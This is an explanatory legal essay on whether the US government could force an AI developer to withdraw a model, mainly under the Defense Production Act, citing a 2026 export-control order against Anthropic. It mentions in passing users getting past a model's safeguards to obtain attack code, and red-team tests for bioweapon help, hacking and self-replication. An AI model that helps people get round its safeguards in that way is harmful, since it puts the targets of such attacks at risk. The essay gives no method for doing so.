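# Can the US government order an AI model withdrawn? The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

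## What a withdrawal order must achieve and where its authority must come from

A withdrawal order is a binding government command to stop offering an AI model to some or all users. No US statute expressly grants the power to issue one, so an official would have to find the authority in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Two candidates are the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with a foreign element after declaring a national emergency. It is unsettled whether either law lets the government force a developer to switch a model off.

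In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The Department acted under a third statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and lifted the order on 30 June. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes an interview with Michael, who holds a senior post at the Defense Department and sits on President Trump's "super intelligence" task force. He said the government would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that refuse to cooperate with it.

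### Five commands that "withdraw the model" can mean

A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the legal answer under the Defense Production Act depends entirely on what the government demands. The same is true of any other statute. "Withdraw the model" can mean at least five commands, which differ in who must act and whether anyone can undo the result.

| Command | Who must act | Can the effect be reversed? |
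|---|---|---|
| Stop serving everyone | The developer, and any cloud company that resells access | Yes, by switching access back on |
| Stop serving foreigners | The same firms, which must also sort users by nationality | Yes |
| Stop internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes, apart from the work missed meanwhile |
| Secure or delete the model weights | Everyone who stores a copy | Securing, yes; deletion, only by training again |
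| Stop further training | The developer, and the owner of any computers it rents | Yes, apart from the lost time |

Stopping service to everyone is technically easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set the model's return for 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls, starting with the company's own products and followed by the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Because other companies also sell access to the model, an order that binds only the developer works only if the developer can shut off that access too. Customers may return less readily. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, predicts that prudent buyers will now split their work across several vendors and hesitate before building critical operations on the most capable American models. She offers no figures, but if she is right, these effects would outlast the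 order.

An order to stop serving foreigners is narrower on paper, but nationality is much harder to check than location. A developer can block internet addresses in another country, but that doesn't exclude foreign nationals in the US, such as a French student in Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the only safe way to comply was to stop serving everyone. A developer that knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. Before the government lifted the controls, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of vetted US organisations, which is much easier to check than the passports of millions of users.

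Neither of these commands stops the developer from using the model itself, for instance to write code or to help build a successor. This hardly matters if the danger is what outsiders might do with the model. But if officials fear the model's own behaviour, or theft from inside the company, internal use may be the main thing they want to stop. The June order did restrict some internal use, because it covered foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign staff may shut out some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem. A ban on internal use is also hard to enforce, because customers wouldn't notice if the company broke it.

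Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An order to secure the weights would limit who can copy or move the files, and the government could relax those limits later. If the weights were deleted, the developer could get the model back only by paying to train it again, and would probably not get quite the same model. An agency that is unsure of its legal authority should be very reluctant to order deletion, because a court that later struck down the order could not restore the weights.

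An order to stop training does not affect a model already in use, though an agency might add one if it feared the next version would be worse. Training has no customers and may involve no foreigners beyond the developer's staff, so an order to stop it is probably the hardest of the five commands to fit under a law about foreign dealings.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

All of this assumes a hosted model, meaning one that runs on servers its developer controls or rents. The user sends a prompt to the server, which runs the weights and sends back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. So when the developer shuts off access, nobody can use the model anywhere.

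The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so people can download them and run the model on their own machines without further help from the developer. The government could order the developer to take down its download page, close its own hosted version and publish no successor, but this would not affect copies already downloaded. The government could then act against American cloud companies that serve the model to paying customers, one at a time, which would at least inconvenience people who lack the hardware to run it themselves. It could do little about copies on servers abroad, for example in Singapore.

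Maldonado makes the same distinction. A power to switch models off applies fully only to hosted ones, and the useful time to intervene with open-weight models is before publication. She also argues that before the government restricts a hosted American model, somebody should show that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems, since otherwise users will move to models that no US authority can patch or monitor. Anthropic claims that the capability was already available elsewhere in June, when its own tests found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If its claim is right, the argument is sound, but it concerns whether an order is wise, and a statute might well permit an order that achieves very little.

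If a thief copies a hosted model's weights and posts them online, the developer is in much the same position as one that published its weights on purpose. Securing the weights therefore preserves the government's ability to withdraw the model later.

### Where the President gets the power

A President cannot command a private company just because the need is urgent. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose when steelworkers called a national strike during the Korean War. A few hours before the strike was due to begin on 9 April 1952, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, according to Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw). The government argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation, and that the President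 had "inherent power" to prevent it.

The Court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. Black wrote that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no statute that authorised the seizure, expressly or by fair implication. Two statutes did let the President take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the Defense Production Act, whose seizure provisions the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

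That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority. Black held that command of the armed forces does not include the power to seize private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, and that the duty to execute the laws does not let the President make them. Truman had ordered the enforcement of his own policy, when his job was to carry out Congress's.

Black's objection to the steel seizure was that the President had made law without Congress, and a President who bans a product on his own authority has done that too. A government lawyer might argue that a withdrawal order is milder, since the developer keeps its property and only has to stop selling a service, but this probably would not help much.

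Lawyers now rely at least as much on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then at its maximum, courts read the power generously, and the challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome tends to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
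3. The act is incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already laid down three procedures for such situations, and Truman had used none of them.

A withdrawal order with no statute behind it would arguably fall in the twilight zone, because Congress appears to have been silent. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that there is still no single comprehensive federal law on AI, and the President's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer would answer that Congress has legislated on when the President may command companies in an emergency, and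 has attached conditions, much as it had for steel. IEEPA, for example, bars the President from regulating trade in information and informational materials. If a court thought that bar covered AI models, a President who ignored it would be acting against the expressed will of Congress.

The government has one argument that Truman lacked. Jackson would give the President the widest latitude in commanding the military "against the outside world for the security of our society", but none when the President turns that command inward over a lawful economic dispute. A model that helps foreign hackers is closer to an outside threat than a domestic wage dispute is. But Jackson was talking about commanding the armed forces, and he was scornful of unwritten emergency powers, which he suspected "would tend to kindle emergencies". Resting a withdrawal order on the Constitution alone would therefore be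 legally risky, and an agency would realistically need a statute.

### The steps of an order

A lawful order requires more than a statute. The full sequence of steps is below, and the steel case illustrates most of them.

1. An official makes a factual finding. Truman's order stated that nearly all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field. For an AI model, the finding might be that users can get past its safeguards and obtain working attack code.
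2. The official identifies a statutory power that fits both the finding and the command. Truman's order failed here, since it cited only "the Constitution and laws of the United States" in general.
3. The President delegates the power to an agency, unless the agency already holds it. Truman chose the Commerce Department, the same department that administers most export controls today.
4. The agency serves the order on the firm. Sawyer issued orders to the steel companies and made their presidents operating managers for the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that its letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.
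5. The law attaches a penalty to refusal. Without one, the government has made a withdrawal request, which the firm is free to decline. By the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser, the administration began with a request in June and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.
6. A court can review the order. The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued. They won an injunction on 30 April, about three weeks after the seizure, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June.

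Eight weeks from order to final judgment is extremely fast for American litigation, but the June 2026 order lasted 18 days. A developer could be right about the law and still have its model offline for the whole period that mattered.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that a company cannot get a court to review such an action, because the executive need not publish its reasons. This seems too strong, since Harvard Law Review notes that someone sued over the June order within eleven days. Cato's argument is more convincing about the finding, because a judge has difficulty testing a factual claim that nobody has written down. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

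### Four questions for each statute

Anyone choosing an authority for a withdrawal order, or judging one already issued, can put the same four questions to each candidate.

*Does it reach a purely domestic service?* IEEPA and export control law both require a foreign party or a transfer that counts as crossing a border. An American using a model in an American data centre involves neither. The June order reached domestic users only by accident, because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign nationals. A developer that could verify nationality would comply by dropping its foreign customers, and Americans would keep using the model.

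The main difficulty with using the Defense Production Act to order a withdrawal is that a power to demand production does not obviously include a power to forbid it. Congress passed the Act to increase production, and the government still uses it that way. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan to spend $150 million under the Act to raise output of petrol and diesel.

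Statutes differ in the finding they require before the government can issue an order. IEEPA requires the president to declare a national emergency, while other statutes may require only a decision by a single department. An easier finding lets the government act faster but leaves a court less to check. Developers will see that as a defect, though the government may not.

Legal authorities differ in how fast the government can use them. An ordinary regulation has to go through public notice and comment. The Commerce Department can avoid that delay by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a given export now needs a licence and takes effect at once. In 1952 the government complained that the Defense Production Act was too slow, but the complaint was about the Act's seizure provisions, so it does not show how quickly officials could use the rest of the Act. For a hosted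 model, a few days' delay means a few more days of risk. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the order has to arrive before publication, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

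## Whether the Defense Production Act can be used to stop a service

Unlike IEEPA and export control law, the Defense Production Act doesn't require a foreign party. That is a clear advantage for a government lawyer who wants a model withdrawn, but the drawback is that Congress wrote the Act to get goods and services produced.

The Act used to be much broader. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, told a House subcommittee that Congress let four of the original seven titles lapse after the Korean War, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages. Of the three that remain, Title III lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, but not forbid anything. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, so a power to withdraw a model would have to come from Title I.

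### Priority ratings and allocation orders

The main provision of Title I is section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511, *Priority in contracts and orders*). Section 101(a) gives the President two powers. He can require firms to accept contracts that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them before any others. Officials do this by attaching a priority rating to an order. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" through an allocation order.

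Priority ratings are routine. According to Levin, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the hurricanes of 2017. In April 2020, the health department used Title I for a $489.4 million contract for General Motors to build 30,000 ventilators. A rating puts the government's order ahead of a company's other orders, but a developer with enough computers could fill the rated order and still serve its other customers. So a rating cannot withdraw a model, except perhaps by using up the computers that the model runs on.

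An allocation order is more promising, but the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In 2009 Congress told agencies to publish their procedures, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out its current ones in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). These rules provide for three types of allocation order.

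| Type of order | What the firm must do | What it might mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Reserve capacity for rated orders that have yet to arrive | Keep some servers free for the Defense Department |
| Directive | Do certain things, or refrain from them | Stop serving a model |
| Allotment | Stay within a maximum quantity for a specific use | Run a model on no more than a fixed number of chips |

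An AI model would fall to the Commerce Department, because a 2012 executive order gave Commerce authority over every resource that no other department handles. Before Commerce can act, another secretary must determine in writing that the programme in question is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The Secretary of Defense does this for military production, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most civilian security matters. Commerce must then write a plan that sets out the suppliers, the quantities and the likely effect on the civilian market. The order must have start and end dates, so officials could not lawfully ban a model "until further notice", although they could presumably renew a short ban.

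A firm that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime under 50 U.S.C. 4513, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a large developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The Act's liability clause (50 U.S.C. 4557) bars claims against a firm for damages that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

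50 U.S.C. 4512, which Counsel Stack reproduces as *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, falls between these two provisions on orders and penalties. It forbids people from accumulating designated materials beyond their reasonable needs, or for resale above market prices. Serving a model to millions of people is roughly the opposite of hoarding it.

### Can a dangerous model be scarce?

Section 101(b) is the first serious obstacle. The President may not use these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly "as to create appreciable hardship". Commerce's rules require the Secretary to put both findings in writing and submit them through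 two White House advisers for the President's approval.

Taking a popular model away from every customer would certainly control its general distribution, so the government would need to explain how the model is scarce. In ordinary English, something is scarce when there is less of it than people need. Copper can be scarce because a ton used for cables can't also be used for shells. A model's weights don't run out, and the developer can run as many copies as it has computers for. Officials worry that too many people can get access to a dangerous model, which is the opposite of scarcity.

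The government might say that computing power is the scarce resource. This would often be true, and a President could honestly make the finding. But he would then have to allocate computing power, presumably by moving some of it to defence work, and that wouldn't necessarily require anyone to stop offering a particular model. Alternatively, he might find that the military needs this very model and that the developer can't serve both the armed forces and the public. That would justify cutting civilian use only until the military had enough, even if the model was still dangerous.

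The hardship finding is even harder to make. Congress added section 101(b) in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953, while ending most government control over civilian markets. It kept an exception for cases in which the military takes so much of a supply that civilians would suffer unless the government managed the rest. An order withdrawing a model would itself cause the disruption and leave no supply to manage.

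A cleverer lawyer would argue that the findings aren't required for a service. Section 101(a) covers "materials, services, and facilities", but section 101(b), which requires the findings, restricts control only of a "material". A hosted model looks much more like a service, because customers receive its answers but never the model itself. In 1991 Congress added "services" to section 101(a) and to the limits on the President's separate energy powers in section 101(c), but not to section 101(b). Read literally, the Act therefore lets the President control the distribution of a service without a finding of scarcity.

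This is probably the government's best textual argument, but there are decent answers to it. The Act defines "materials" to include technical information and services ancillary to the use of a product. When President Trump invoked Title I for medical supplies in March 2020, he made the section 101(b) findings for "health and medical resources" generally, and his order treated the power to control their civilian distribution as "including applicable services". That suggests the executive branch itself thought at least some services needed the findings. The literal reading would also require a President to prove scarcity before rationing bandages but not before closing every private hospital. That result is odd enough that a judge would look hard for another reading.

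### The argument that "allocate" includes "stop"

Even if section 101(b) does not block the order, the government must still show that Title I includes a power to stop a service.

Section 101(a) is very broad. It lets the President allocate services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. A government lawyer would argue that giving civilians a share of zero is still an allocation. Because a hosted model runs in a data centre, the lawyer could describe the order as allocating either a service or a facility. The purpose requirement is also easy to meet, because the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Withdrawing a model that helps criminals break into water utilities would surely qualify.

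Commerce's rules offer even stronger support for a withdrawal order. *Allocation Actions*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines a directive as an action that "requires a person to take or refrain from taking certain actions". Its examples include orders to "stop or reduce production of an item" and to "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities".

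However, Commerce cannot give itself a power that Congress withheld. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency that administers it. The definition of a directive is therefore little more than evidence of how officials have understood the Act.

The same rules also set limits that a withdrawal order would struggle to meet. Commerce may issue allocation orders only when priority ratings would leave defence needs unmet, or when using ratings would severely disrupt supplies to the normal economy. It may not use allocation orders to ration goods or services at the retail level, and an order deciding which members of the public can use a chatbot might well do that. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and may not make anyone give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian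 market". An order that withdrew one developer's model from all its customers, while competitors kept selling theirs, would clearly breach this requirement.

Commerce could rewrite its rules, but Congress requires it to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure. That normally means public notice and comment, which would probably take too long in an emergency. If Commerce skipped the procedure by claiming an urgent need, the developer would have another ground for a lawsuit.

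### Colour television, gold mines and face masks

The US government has ordered companies to stop making lawful products before. The best-known case under the Defense Production Act is colour television. In June 1951 CBS began commercial broadcasts with a colour system that ordinary sets could not display. That October Charles E. Wilson, the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization, asked CBS to stop making colour sets in order to save materials during the Korean War, and CBS agreed. In November the National Production Authority, the Commerce Department agency that then ran priorities and allocations, issued Order M-90, which banned the whole industry from making colour sets. It loosened the ban in 1952 and lifted it in March 1953.

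The Authority's power to issue such orders came from section 101, so M-90 is an example of officials using Title I to forbid a consumer product, but it would be of limited use in court. The ban predates section 101(b), and an official repeating it today would have to make the findings on scarcity and hardship. Section 101 also did not mention services in 1951, and M-90 applied to the manufacture of sets; CBS ended its colour broadcasts itself. The company had little reason to challenge the order in court, since it had sold only about a hundred colour sets. David Sarnoff, who ran its rival RCA, complained that CBS had engineered the whole episode to get out of a failing business.

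In October 1942 the War Production Board issued Order L-208, which closed gold mines it considered inessential to the war. The owners later sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing. The government had not occupied or used the mines, and the Court treated the owners' losses as a result of wartime regulation. In one respect the mine closures are closer to a model withdrawal than colour television is, because the government had no use for the mines and only wanted the mining to stop.

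But the Board relied on wartime laws, because the Defense Production Act did not exist until 1950. The main one was a 1940 statute, since expired, that Congress had expanded in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. It gave the President an allocation power in almost the same words that Congress used in the 1950 Act. A government lawyer could fairly argue that Congress knew officials had closed mines under those words and chose to repeat them. A developer would reply that the wartime power applied only where defence needs would cause a shortage of materials or facilities, and that Congress brought back a shortage requirement for civilian markets in 1953.

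*Central Eureka* is more useful for deciding whether the government owes compensation than whether it has the authority to stop a service. If an order to suspend a model is valid, the developer probably can't recover its lost revenue from the government. An order to delete the weights might be different, because it would destroy the property rather than just stop its use.

In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in Title I to stop companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval. This may be the best modern precedent. The restriction was imposed in peacetime, and on its face it resembles an order to cut foreign users off from a model.

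In all these cases, though, officials could point to something that the ban freed for a more urgent use. Television makers had been using scarce metals, and the Authority also wanted their engineers for military electronics. Gold mines used miners and machinery that copper mines needed, and exporting masks left fewer for American hospitals. Whether or not the plans worked, they show how officials understood the power. Withdrawing a dangerous model would serve the government's purpose even if nobody else received anything and the developer's servers stood idle.

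### Why a court would probably refuse

A judge would therefore have to decide whether the power to allocate includes a power to suppress something because it is harmful. The ordinary meaning of "allocate" weighs against that reading, because to allocate something is to divide it among people or uses, and destroying it does neither.

The rest of the Act supports the same conclusion. Levin describes its purpose as maintaining and enhancing domestic industry, and successive governments have used it to obtain vaccines, missiles and baby formula. Officials used it to impose a reporting duty on AI developers in 2023, and the Pentagon threatened to use it in February 2026. In both cases, they wanted the companies to provide more. The many US laws for taking harmful products off the market generally define the harm and set out what officials must prove. Title I does neither, so an official who applied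 it to a dangerous model would have to invent both the safety standard and the remedy.

The government would also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute to grant a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. He also makes the best counterargument, which is that the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress granted powers of compulsion deliberately. In his view, a demand becomes harder to defend the further it strays from priority access to an existing product. He was writing about demands to supply a model, and an order to withdraw one is even further from priority access.

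If a court read section 101(b) as a deliberate refusal of this power, it would put the order in Justice Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest. A direct withdrawal order under Title I would probably fail, but the outcome is less certain than the statute's text suggests. Judges are reluctant to block defence measures in a real emergency, and a short order backed by a plausible claim that computing power is scarce might stay in force long enough to achieve its purpose.

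### Taking the computers instead

That story suggests an indirect method. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips. It uses 40,000 to serve a model that officials want off the market, and the other 60,000 for training and other models. The government can't find a clear legal basis for banning the model, so it decides to take the chips.

1. The Secretary of Defense determines in writing that a military computing project is necessary to promote the national defence. If the project is real, this step is sound.
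2. The Defense Department places a priority-rated order for the use of 40,000 chips. By default a firm may reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, and this developer sells answers from its models, not raw computing time. But Commerce can direct otherwise. The developer then accepts the order and pauses some of its training, and the model stays up.
3. Commerce issues a directive that diverts the particular 40,000 chips on which the model runs. Its rules expressly allow it to move facilities "from one purpose to another". The developer shifts the model to its remaining chips, or leaves it available through the cloud companies that resell it, and the model still stays up, perhaps more slowly.
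4. Commerce forbids the developer to run the model on any other machine.

Only the fourth step withdraws the model, and it does not help the military project, which already has its 40,000 chips. A court would be most likely to see pretext in this step, meaning that the government's stated reason was not its real one.

Other facts could reveal sooner that the order's real purpose was to stop the service. The military project might be new, or much smaller than the capacity taken for it. The chips might sit idle after the transfer. The developer might have refused a withdrawal request the week before, or the order might be due to end when the developer fixed the model's safeguards rather than when the project finished. Commerce's own rules would help a challenger, because the Department must write down the order's objective, the quantities it needs and what it will do to limit the disruption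 to civilians.

The Supreme Court has rejected a pretext of this kind before. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it set aside the Department's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived their explanation. Judges would defer more to the government on national defence than on the census. If the military really needed the chips, a court would probably uphold the transfer, even if some officials were also glad to see the model withdrawn. Lawfully diverting chips could still make a model slower, more expensive or harder to get, but the developer would decide which of its services to cut.

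### An Act that expires on 11 December

Most of the Act, including all of section 101 except some of its energy powers, expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it for a few months before extending it to 30 September 2026 in the annual defence authorization law.

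Section 2004 of the September stopgap, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, extended the Defense Production Act from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The clause was in the draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee published as *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) in early August, and it is in the final text that the Congressional Record (2026) printed when the House took up the bill on 1 September. The bill passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Smith's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

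Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers had only a handful of working days left before the deadline and that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House has suggested one that runs to 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A new stopgap would extend the Defense Production Act only if it included another clause like section 2004. Congress could also extend the Act through this year's defence authorization bill, as it did last December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists that bill among the work Congress hopes to finish before the end of the year.

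If the Act lapses, the government loses the powers that a withdrawal order would need, though a few provisions survive, including the liability clause and the section on voluntary agreements with industry. An order planned for December 2026 could therefore rely on the Act only if it were still in force. Congress can renew the Act retroactively, as it did after a lapse of about ten months in 1990 and 1991. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could not later punish a developer for ignoring an order that no statute authorized at the time.

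### What H.R. 7688 would change

A longer renewal is pending in the House. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 30 September 2031, and the Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had no Senate companion as of mid-August. In June a member apparently tried to attach it to the defence authorization bill, since an amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) has the same wording on Title I.

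The reported text, the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would narrow Title I in several ways:

- It would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that the President would have to deem an order necessary to promote the national defence.
- The President could control a civilian market only in order to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The existing findings on scarcity and hardship would stay.
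- Such control could last no more than one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days if the President reports to Congress that defence needs require it.

The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobedience from $10,000 to $100,000.

The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition as applying to any use of Title I, but the bill's wording is narrower. The condition is in section 101(b), which concerns civilian markets, so the Pentagon could keep rating its ordinary contracts without an emergency.

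The bill's changes would restrict a withdrawal order less than they appear to. The President declares national emergencies himself and could easily declare one over a dangerous model. One year is also long enough, given that the June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Deleting "or appropriate" would help a developer somewhat, particularly if a narrower measure could have dealt with the danger. But the bill neither grants nor rules out a power to stop a service on safety grounds. It also leaves the word "material" in section 101(b) unchanged, so the government could still argue that a hosted model is a service and that none of these limits apply to it.

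## How the Defense Production Act has been used on AI developers

No administration has used the Defense Production Act to take an AI model off the market, but officials have turned to it twice with AI developers. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on their most powerful models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. Anyone arguing about a withdrawal order under the Act will probably cite both cases.

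### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act". It covered any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". This was the order's term for a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Each company had to tell the government about:

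- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model cause harm.

Until the government published guidance on testing, the last item covered any tests the company had already run on certain dangers, including helping people obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

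The order set its thresholds as numbers of computing operations, which are single calculations such as an addition. A company can estimate the number for a model before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Who had to report | Threshold in the 2023 order | Change that Commerce proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | None |
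| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training | Cover them in a separate survey |
| Owners of computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits a second | Links above 300 gigabits a second, and no single-site condition |

A computing cluster that just met the cluster threshold, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to train a model that exceeded the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

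The legal basis was section 705 in Title VII of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555). It lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this authority includes studies "assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Wilfully refusing to comply carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying an order under Title I.

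The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the plan at a Stanford event but did not say what the government might do with the answers, according to an article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced on 29 January that the government had used the Act to "compel" developers to report safety test results. Those results may have been hard to compare. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that companies had committed to certain categories of test but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

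In September 2024 Commerce proposed turning this one-off survey into a permanent reporting requirement. The draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have companies notify Commerce every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer Commerce's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. Commerce estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, which is very little for firms of this size.

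The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the online AI policy tracker AGORA. President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The rescission ended the instruction to collect reports but left Commerce's power to collect them in place. Commerce had relied on authority it already held under the 2012 executive order on the Act, so it could presumably send a new survey without a new order from the President. That power might survive a lapse in the Act. Section 705 lets the President use it for two years after the Act ceases to have effect, although the Code also lists the section among those that expire.

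### Was it a survey or a regulation?

Critics objected that Biden had stretched a law about production into general regulation of AI. Mehra (2025) makes this case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She accepts that section 705 is worded broadly, but argues that it covers only information needed to administer the Act, which exists to make sure that critical goods are available when the country's defence requires them, and that AI was not in short supply. She thinks the government mainly wanted the reports to help it write future rules, and that a court might have applied the major questions doctrine. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, complains more broadly that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool" of presidential intervention in the economy.

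Officials' public statements gave the critics some support because they did not sound like descriptions of a study of industrial capacity. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar". When Commerce published its draft rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security described the information in a press release as vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

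The government answered that it routinely surveys industries under the Act. The Bureau already studied critical sectors at the request of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, and it planned to collect the AI reports under the same standing paperwork approval. The government also said the military needed to know which AI models existed, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them, because manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, satellites and security software.

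This answer is probably legally sufficient. Most of the Bureau's surveys cover employment, finances and supply chains, so questions about biological weapons tests were unusual. But Congress did not limit section 705 to routine questions, and a government preparing its defences has an obvious interest in what these models can do. Much of Mehra's evidence about bias and lost jobs comes from the order's opening statements of purpose, and section 4.2 did not require reports on either. She also suggests that courts would defer to a President who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. No developer appears to have challenged the survey in court, so there is no ruling on the question.

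### What Commerce could do about a bad test result

Even if the reporting duty was lawful, it gave the government no power to withdraw a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, finds that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and reports this to Commerce in full and on time. The crime is withholding the information, so the developer has done everything section 705 requires and could release the model the next day.

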